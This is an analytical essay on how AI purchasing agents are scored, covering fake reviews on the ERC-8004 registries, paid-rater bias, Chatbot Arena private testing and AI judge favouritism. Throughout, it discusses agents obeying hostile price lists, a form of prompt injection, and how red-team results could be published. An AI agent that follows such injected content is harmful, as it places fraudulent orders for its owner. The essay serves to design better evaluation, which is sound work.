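Agents can also fail together, since one attack text may work on many of them. If 100 certified agents, each with $1 million of cover, fell to the same attack in a week, the claims would total $100 million, well above the roughly €47 million that TecnoAndroid reports AIUC has raised. Insurers usually pass part of such a risk to other insurers, which makes buyers more likely to be paid. But passing on losses also reduces what AIUC loses when it certifies a bad agent, so the manufacturer should ask how much of the first loss AIUC keeps.

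## The case for open records that anyone can recompute

The manufacturer has to trust that the scorer measured honestly and added up correctly, whether the scorer is a seller, a charity, a paid rater or an insurer. Supporters of open records want to make that trust unnecessary. If all the evidence about an agent and the scoring formula are public, the manufacturer can calculate the score itself, so it matters much less who owns or pays the scorer.

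The case for open records is strongest when a marketplace scores its own product. With an open record, the manufacturer could recompute the 91 and the 84, see how little weight security had, increase it and watch the ranking change. The marketplace could not quietly delete a complaint about its own agent, because it would not control the record. Rival scorers could also use the same evidence, so an agent would not have to rebuild its reputation whenever a buyer preferred a different formula. ERC-8004 has no official score because, as Singh (2026) recounts in *What is ERC-8004?*, participants in early discussion of the standard warned that one would invite monopoly and gaming.

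### Three registries and one rule

ERC-8004 keeps its records on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain and no single company can edit. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores feedback. The validation registry would store verdicts from third parties who check an agent's work.

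Anyone with a wallet (an account on the blockchain) can rate any agent without registering, putting down a deposit or showing that they have used it. The only exception is that the registry's software blocks ratings from an agent's registered owner and operators. A seller can get around this by opening a new wallet, which is free, sending it a few cents for fees and posting the rating from there.

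The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was stricter. When an agent accepted a client's task, it had to authorize the client to leave feedback. This kept strangers out, but a seller could still authorize its own wallets and refuse to authorize customers it expected to complain. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the authorization, with the caveat that fake reviewers could still inflate an agent's reputation. The deployed version doesn't require authorization, so unhappy customers can post ratings without the seller's permission, but so can competitors who want to ruin the agent.

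Owners can also sell an agent's identity, and its reputation goes with it. Singh advises buyers to check for changes of ownership before they trust an agent's history.

### Two published formulas

HOL's HCS-25, a draft method for scoring agents, models and tools, lists 17 sources of evidence and a default weight for each. The total is a weighted average of components on a scale from 0 to 100. The sample agent has 99.7 for uptime, 73.1 for credibility, 92.3 and 85 for two checks on its outputs, and 86 for arithmetic, which counts half. Its total is

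(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 = 87.4

which matches the published score. The list of weights is more revealing than the sum. The largest, 6, goes to a model's win rate in Chatbot Arena, which pits models against each other in pairs. A model's size has a weight of 2 and ERC-8004 feedback a weight of 1, and none of the 17 sources is a red-team test. A manufacturer worried about hostile price lists can see at once that this score is not for it, which few private scores would let it do.

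Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, a draft standard that expired in September 2026, uses only two records from the past 90 days: tasks in a web browser, and sales in which a third party holds the payment until delivery. The score runs from 0 to 1,000:

400 × s₁ × min(1, n₁/100) + 600 × s₂ × min(1, n₂/50)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the success rates for tasks and sales, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks and sales. The draft's example is an agent that succeeded in 76 of 80 tasks and 38 of 40 sales. The formula gives 304 + 456 = 760, but the draft prints 759. The one-point difference is harmless, and readers can spot it only because the formula is public.

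The records behind SwarmScore are less open. An outside auditor has to ask SwarmScore for the transaction logs. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which issues the scores. Each score is signed with a secret key that is also needed to check the signature, so anyone who can check a score can also forge one.

SwarmScore also affects when a seller gets paid. At a score of 700, the marketplace holds back only 44% of the payment, so on a $1,000 order the agent has $560 before it delivers anything. That gives a seller who controls a few buyer accounts a reason to cheat. Stone lists such accounts among the known attacks and says this version of SwarmScore doesn't measure safety.

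Recomputing a score catches bad arithmetic and exposes odd weights. It can't show that uptime really was 99.7% or that the 40 buyers existed.

### What the ERC-8004 record contains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a June 2026 study by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, tested how useful an open record is in practice. It covers ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, when the three blockchains held 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service.

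| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to serve as a trust score, and the record met none of them.

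The ratings in an average must measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers enter almost any number and label it as they like. Some rate out of 100, some rate out of 5, and some enter 1 for "yes". On Base, 730 of the values above 100 were revenue figures. Ratings with the same label can also use different scales. Ethereum's 19 ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4, yet a quarter of them are 86 or higher. When an agent's average mixes these scales, a rating of five out of five can lower it.

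**Resistance to a few bad ratings.** The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean, and it accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one more rating can move the mean to any target τ, provided its value is

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

Each rating should come from someone who dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a typical case, a rating of 80 whose only comment is that the agent's makers are "going to change the industry". Reviewers may have used an agent without leaving such evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payments. They found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never sent the type of transfer used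 by x402, a common payment system for agents. Some of them may have used free agents or paid in another way, but probably not most.

Changing a score should cost more than the change is worth. On Base, a rating costs about $0.0027 in fees, and one top rating is enough to raise the median agent's score to 90 out of 100. The median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. That is too little to attract a serious thief, but the fee doesn't rise with the stakes, so a fake rating would cost the same for an agent that handles million-dollar orders.

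Among 159 agents rated on both the BNB and Base blockchains, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is another reason to doubt the ratings, because an agent's two scores should roughly agree if they reflect how good it is.

In fairness to ERC-8004, its designers never offered the raw average as a trust score. They warn in the standard that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to fake reviewers, and they expect other services to do the filtering. But someone then has to decide which reviewers to include, and a manufacturer that can't do this itself must trust whoever does. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

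### Who wrote the ratings

Sybil reviewers are multiple identities controlled by one party. A new wallet normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing who first sent each reviewer that currency. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, all three belong to the same tree. They counted reviewers who shared a tree, on one blockchain or across several, as candidates for a coordinated campaign.

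This test can wrongly flag honest people, because customers who withdraw currency from the same exchange may share a first funder without knowing each other. An app that sends new users a little currency to cover their fees would link them in the same way. The study doesn't mention removing exchanges' wallets.

The test can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source, and it ignores wallets first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. On Base, one operator used such a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

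The flags are therefore evidence of shared funding, but they don't prove fraud. The BNB percentage also comes from a small group, about 45 of 76 reviewers. But in the largest cases, the reviewers' behavior makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. On BNB, 20 wallets linked by one funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70.

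Some of the suspect ratings lowered agents' scores. Among agents with other feedback left, removing the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, raised them by 9.1 on BNB and barely changed them on Base. The drop on Ethereum suggests that people were promoting agents there, especially since it was larger, at 15.9 points, for agents with a working service. The pattern on BNB and Base looks more like software posting in bulk.

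The study also supports the case for open records. The public ledger did not prevent fake reviews, but it let outsiders expose them by tracing the money. Outsiders could do the same with a private marketplace's reviews only if the marketplace agreed.

### What a median would change

Capping ratings at 100 prevents the attack with a single huge number, but a seller can still post many top ratings. To lift an agent with n ratings from a mean of m to a target τ, it needs

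k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. If the purchasing agent has ten ratings averaging 80, reaching 90 takes 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 top ratings. At Base's prices, that would cost less than three cents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. The table shows how the mean and the median respond if all ten honest ratings are 80.

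| Fake ratings of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 80 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 11 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 30 | 95 | 100 |

The median doesn't move until there are as many fake ratings as honest ones, but then one more fake rating is enough to control it. A seller who wants a score of 95 needs 30 fake ratings against the mean but only 11 against the median. The median therefore protects well against fake ratings when an agent has 1,000 real customers, but poorly when the agent is new. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, and five fake ratings, enough to outvote four honest ones, would cost about 1.4 cents in total.

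### Fixing the scales and checking the payments

The scale problem is the easiest to fix. Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that gives each label a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software can determine whether a high number is good. Some services already apply their own rules. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, counts only values from 0 to 100 whose labels look like scores. This excludes revenue figures, but a rating of five out of five could still be counted as 5 out of 100.

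Limiting each reviewer's influence is also simple, and would have helped with the wallet on Base that rated the same agent 1,181 times. It does little against someone who uses many wallets, so the study recommends grouping reviewers by who funded them and capping each group's influence. Ratings from customers of a large exchange could then count for very little, because the funding test can wrongly group them together.

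Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but only if the registry checks the proof. Reviewers can currently enter anything they like. On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of the feedback that came with a payment proof, the same share as for feedback with no evidence. Checking is also difficult because 668 of the 669 payment references on Base led to a single shared account that holds money for many agents, so the payment alone didn't show which agent had earned it.

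A seller can also use a second wallet to buy its own agent. The payment is genuine, but the seller gets the money back minus fees. A sales commission would make this expensive for an outside developer. If an agent costs $500 and the marketplace takes 10%, ten fake reviews cost the developer $500 in commissions. But the marketplace in the manufacturer's example would pay that commission to itself when it bought its own agent, so its fake reviews would cost almost nothing.

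### Limiting the damage instead of the reviews

Fake identities matter less if they can't increase the amount of money at risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system designed on that principle. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others it has dealt with. The manufacturer can pay an unfamiliar seller only through chains of participants whose unused trust covers the payment, and the system sets that trust aside when the payment goes through. If the manufacturer is satisfied, the system releases the trust and adds a direct link from the manufacturer to the seller, worth the amount paid. If the manufacturer complains, the system permanently removes the trust.

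A fraudster can create 10,000 agents that vouch for one another, but an honest buyer's payment can reach them only through a link from an honest participant. If those links add up to $20,000, honest buyers can't have more than $20,000 at risk at one time, however many agents the fraudster creates.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, on artificial networks and on one built from real Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, whereas under two simple scoring rules that counted everyone's feedback, it grew in proportion to the number of identities, up to 10,000 times the limit. The result follows mathematically from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the system works as intended.

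AgentValve would turn away many honest sellers until the market grew, because it often fails to find payment routes in sparse networks. In the Ethereum network, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, it found a route for at most half of 100 sample payments. In the denser artificial networks, with looser limits on routes, it found one for nearly all of them. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* also describes a sparse network in which agents rarely rate each other.

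The design doesn't remove the need for a trusted party either. It starts from participants, called TrustRoots, who are assumed to be honest. Someone has to choose them, and a marketplace could choose itself as one. The limit also applies only at any one time, because if a buyer doesn't notice a failure before the feedback deadline, the system frees the trust and the fraudster can use it again, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

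### What honest customers can't see

Security failures are the ones buyers are most likely to miss. The purchasing agent in the earlier monitoring example obeys 5% of hostile price lists but places only five hijacked orders in a million. If 1,000 customers place 200 orders each, the expected number of hijacked orders is one. If one occurs, the other 999 customers have no such incident to report, and the affected customer may think the agent simply picked an expensive supplier. Even if every review is genuine, the agent's reputation would be almost the same as that of an agent that resisted every attack.

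A participant in the *ERC-8004* forum discussion suggested an incident registry that requires a deposit from anyone who reports an agent, to discourage false reports. This could help when the failure is obvious. But a customer who suspects that an order was hijacked and can't prove it would risk losing the deposit to warn other people.

Someone therefore has to attack the agent on purpose and vouch for the result, and the validation registry would be the obvious place to publish it. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), a requester names an agent and a validator and can link to a test specification. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100. A red team could publish its verdict on the purchasing agent this way, with the version tested and the number of attacks in the linked file.

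So far, the open record has no place for test results on the official main networks. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry there up to May 2026. In September, Singh reported that the registry had been sent back for rework and was not part of the official release. He also reported that teams needing validation were using specific providers instead. The open record does contain plenty of customer ratings, but many of them are suspect.

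The validation methods that the standard's designers describe would not fill the gap alone. A validator can rerun a task and compare the outputs, hardware can prove which code ran, and a cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer. An agent could pass all these checks and still follow a malicious price list.

Who picks the validator also matters. In Ethereum's earlier draft, only the agent's owner or operator could request validation, and they named the validator in the request. A seller could therefore shop for a lenient one, just as it can with a paid rater. In the version that Quicknode describes, anyone can open a request, so the manufacturer could choose its own red team. The reworked registry should keep requests open to anyone and add a field for who paid.

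Red-teaming also limits how open the evidence can be. Nobody else can recompute the score unless the red team publishes its attacks, but then thieves can use them and sellers can train their agents to resist those particular texts. As a compromise, the red team can publish a digital fingerprint of the attacks with the score, using a field that the earlier draft already has, and publish the attacks themselves once the developer has fixed the faults. But the manufacturer has to make its buying decision before the attacks are published, so it still has to trust the red team's result.

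## Whether payment and ownership change the verdict

A buyer who can't verify a red team's result needs to know whether the team would have reported something different if someone else had paid. Comparing the scores of paid and unpaid evaluators can't settle this, because sellers with weak products may seek out lenient evaluators. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who paid the auditors for a random set of factories and then checked the auditors' readings.

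### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to send the regulator a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor.

On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. In practice, the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

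For about half the plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half received 52,500. The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other plants, without warning the auditors.

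| Measure | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as over the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at the reformed plants, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest firms.

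Average pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. By the same logic, honest scores would make agents safer only if a bad score had consequences for the seller.

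The trial can measure only the combined effect of the reforms, because the researchers introduced the main parts together and had too few plants to test each one alone. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize the timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated their readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win them work if they were not randomly assigned.

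A levy on sales may therefore not be enough to pay evaluators of agents without bias, because it copies the central fund but not the repeat tests or the bonus for accuracy. The trial is also evidence against relying on rotation alone, since Gujarat's three-year limit was much stricter than the ten years the EU allows auditors of large platforms.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to agent scores, because two honest red teams using different attacks may disagree about the same agent, whereas two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. But evaluators have the same incentive to be lenient wherever a seller can choose its evaluator and replace a strict one.

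A cluster of barely passing results, like the one in Gujarat, would be easy to look for. If many manufacturers require a score of 70, a cluster of agents at 71 and 72 would be suspicious. It wouldn't prove dishonesty, because developers may stop improving an agent once it passes. Duflo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity about plants just under the limit, and only the repeat readings resolved it.

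### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Bond ratings provide a test of payment that is closer to scoring, although it was not randomized. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

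Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the safety of bonds is unlikely to explain the rise, because it was measured against Moody's ratings.

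A higher rating can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after raters started charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors. This could mean that S&P had been too harsh before. Larger fees might also have paid for more careful analysis of the bonds whose ratings rose. The switch is therefore good evidence that payment affects ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

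Other comparisons give stronger evidence that business interests affect ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite evidence from within a single agency, where a surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

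The second result is relevant to ownership because both teams worked for the same company. It gives some support to the idea that a marketplace should score agents through a unit separate from its sales staff. It doesn't show that such a unit would be as accurate as an outsider, and neither team was rating its own employer's products.

Charging buyers doesn't remove every bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) finds that investors' own positions are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. An agent scorer funded by subscriptions could face similar pressure. A manufacturer that has already connected a purchasing agent to its accounts may not welcome a low score for that agent, especially if the manager who chose it also approves the subscription.

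Based on the bond studies, agent scores will probably rise when sellers start paying for them, and rise most for the sellers who bring in the most money. It is harder to establish for agents than for bonds whether the higher scores are less accurate, because hijacked orders can go unnoticed.

### Whether more raters help

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition from a third rater. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

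Where Fitch had more of the market, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings were also worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a high rating, compared with 2.2 times when its share was large. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have reduced the future profits that a good reputation protects. They also consider ratings shopping, in which a company looks for a favourable rater.

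The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. This challenges the claim about higher ratings more directly than the claim about worse predictions of default. Together, the two studies don't establish that competition harms ratings, but they give little reason to expect that it will fix them.

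### A model of ratings shopping

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) shows how competition among raters could make things worse. In its model, half of all investments are good and half are bad. A rater announces its fee, studies the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it decides to publish that rating. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust any rating they see.

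An issuer won't buy a bad rating, so a rater that has found a problem earns its fee only by hiding it. If the investment later fails, investors discover the lie and the rater loses its future profits. Suppose the rater's analysis is right with probability a, a bad investment fails with probability d, and the future profits are worth V. The rater inflates the rating when

fee > a × d × V

With a = 0.8 and future profits worth ten fees, a rater facing a 50% chance of failure expects to lose four fees by lying, so it tells the truth. If the chance of failure is only 10%, it expects to lose 0.8 of a fee, so it lies. Trusting investors increase the temptation because they pay more for highly rated investments, which lets the rater charge more.

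With two raters, the issuer can publish the better rating and drop the other. This works even if both raters are honest, because honest raters make mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one rater and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. With five raters, the chance is 67%.

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, two raters serve the market worse than one over a broad range of conditions, because the harm from issuers shopping for ratings is often greater than the benefit of the extra information a second rating could give investors. The result depends on having enough trusting investors, raters that make mistakes, and issuers that can hide ratings they dislike.

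All three conditions can hold for agents. A gateway that checks only whether a score exceeds 70 is a trusting investor by design, red teams make mistakes, and a seller can commission three tests and publish one. But the model also assumes that investors can always tell after a failure whether the rater lied. This fits agents badly, because a false pass may just be bad luck. That effectively makes d smaller for agents and lying safer for the rater.

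Bolton and colleagues also use the model to test remedies. If the issuer pays before it sees the rating, the rater gains nothing by inflating it, but the issuer can still hide a bad result. Requiring every rating to be published prevents this. Payment in advance may also make raters careless, since they earn the same for poor work, so someone has to inspect their methods. A marketplace could adopt all three measures without changing who pays. The manufacturer could get some of the same benefit on its own by treating a missing score as a bad one.

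### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Something similar to ratings shopping has happened in AI, without a fee for a favourable result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from its wins and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests.

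"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and didn't have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 and Google tested 10 in early 2025, while academic laboratories tested none. A company could then release the version with the highest score, even though that score was partly due to chance.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper gives two figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the result depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

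Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But picking the best of many noisy scores still inflates the result. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

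Luck explains only part of the gain. Two versions of a larger model, trained slightly differently, scored 1,097 and 1,059. If voters really prefer the higher-scoring version, its lead will persist as more votes come in. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The objection is that a version selected to please Arena's voters may be no better at anything else.

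Arena also denied favouritism. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. The critics therefore had a commercial interest too, though this doesn't affect their count of Meta's private versions.

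After the criticism, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label, although the best of ten identical copies would still start about 15 points too high at the same level of noise. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response skipped the main issue, that companies could discard bad scores without publishing them.

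Access to the test also gave companies data to train their models on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the gain may not appear on the live site.

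This evidence applies well to agent scores, because the same mechanism can operate wherever tests are noisy and a seller can choose among results. A marketplace that let favoured developers practise on its test platform would create the same problem, even if it charged everyone the same fee. The size of the effect won't carry over, because votes on chat answers are a different measure from attacks on a purchasing agent.

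Arena began as a project by researchers at UC Berkeley, according to Contrary Research, and is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. Its customers can therefore include developers it ranks. The 2025 findings predate most of these sales and don't show whether they have affected any ranking, but AEF-1 would require an evaluator to disclose this kind of commercial tie.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

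The dispute over FrontierMath involved funding for the test itself. Epoch AI, a research group, released this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, and around the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but it had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on them.

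Critics objected that some mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open and said it would hold back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen. It has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The public model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, so the gap between Epoch's result and OpenAI's doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems.

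Funding can make a score misleading even when the evaluator runs the test honestly. A seller that pays for a set of hostile price lists and receives a copy can train its purchasing agent to resist those lists. As with FrontierMath, the remedy is to keep some attacks hidden from all sellers and publish the score on those separately.

### AI judges and their own model families

A seller's influence can also enter a score when the AI judge and the agent's model come from the same company. The judge might be biased towards that company's models, but it might also rate them highly because they are good.

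Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations. They had a judge from each of four open-weight model families compare answers from every pair of families, for a total of 9,312 judgments. When a judge's own family was in the pair, a different model from that family had written the answers.

The obvious measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others. That measure mostly tracks quality, because a good family does well with every judge. Awuni and colleagues instead held the family fixed and compared the judges. If P(j, f) is the average support that judge j gives family f, the measure is

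P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the other three judges

The table gives the results as percentages. A family that won half its comparisons would score 50.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Favouritism | What the obvious measure gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
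| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi favoured related models by the same amount, although the obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. Yi's answers were weak, and its own judge marked them down too, but less than the other judges did. More than half of Qwen's apparent bias came from the higher quality of its answers.

The preference also didn't shrink after accounting for human verdicts on 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed. The annotators had agreed on only two thirds of all the items they saw, so they could still have missed small differences in quality. Familiarity may partly explain the preference, since each judge could predict its relatives' text more easily. Accounting for this predictability cut the measured preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

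Other studies confirm the problem but don't show that it is universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared AI judges with an independent judge and found that the AI judges favoured their own answers and those of other models in their family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer, so that a judge isn't counted as biased for scoring a good answer highly. But *UDA* (2025) found that on one dataset judges ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

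An issuer therefore can't subtract a standard seven points from every score that a related judge gives. It has to either avoid related judges or measure the bias of the one it uses.

Order of presentation caused more error than family. When Awuni and colleagues showed the same two answers in the opposite order, the judges named a different winner 55.4% of the time, more often than the 50% expected by chance. Averaging over both orders removes this effect, but an issuer that runs each comparison once would mostly be measuring which answer came first.

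Only part of this applies to a purchasing agent. The judges were older open models, and they compared chat answers, where quality is partly a matter of taste. Awuni and colleagues did not test the closed models that many evaluators use, or tasks with checkable answers. A simple program can check the records to see whether an agent paid the wrong supplier. Favouritism can more easily affect components that require judgement, such as whether a plan was sensible or a refusal was appropriate. In *AgentAudit*, planning and alignment alone make up 20% of the score.

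### A study of agents themselves

None of these studies compares a seller's score with an outsider's score for the same agents. A researcher could do so by holding the agent fixed and comparing the scorers, the same method that revealed flaws in the AI judges.

Suppose the marketplace gives its own purchasing agent 91 and the rival 84, while an outside laboratory gives them 86 and 85. The marketplace is five points more generous than the laboratory to its own agent and one point stricter with the rival. Its favouritism is

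(91 − 86) − (84 − 85) = 6 points

A marketplace that was equally lenient with everyone would score zero on this measure. Scores are noisy, so one pair of agents would be weak evidence, and the researcher would need many agents from several marketplaces.

Payment is easier to study because a researcher can randomize it. Two evaluators could score each agent, one chosen and paid by the seller and the other drawn at random by the researcher and paid from a fund. If evaluators' scores for the same agent have a standard deviation of four points, as in the earlier example, about 63 agents would be enough to detect an average difference of two points with 80% power. At $2,000 a test, the 126 tests would cost $252,000.

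A third score, from an evaluator that the researcher drew but the seller paid, would separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice, which the Gujarat trial couldn't do. Adding this score would raise the cost to $378,000. The researcher could also tell half the evaluators that someone would repeat their tests, to see how much of the improvement in Gujarat might have come from the fear of being caught.

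The study would still need to determine which scores were accurate. A marketplace that has read its own agent's logs might score it higher because it knows the agent better, just as S&P might have raised its ratings because it had learned more. To check this, the researcher would have to follow the agents after the tests and attack them at intervals with new hostile price lists. If the marketplace's agents resisted those attacks as well as its scores predicted, the higher scores would have come from better knowledge of the agents rather than bias.

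## Whether outside evaluators get enough access and time

If an outside laboratory scores an agent lower than the seller does, the laboratory may be stricter, or it may have seen less of the agent. The seller has the logs, the hidden instructions and as much time as it wants. The laboratory earns nothing from the sale, but it depends on the seller for anything it can't buy, and that dependence can also influence its verdict.

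METR acknowledges that its own ties to AI companies could affect its independence. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it wrote that working with unreleased models and using the companies' products for free give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Supporters of inside teams can fairly question how independent METR is, although an employee's ties to the company are closer.

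### How much time evaluators get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. According to SecureBio's disclosure, it narrowed its assessment to fit and then got four days. The disclosure notes that AEF-1 says evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse.

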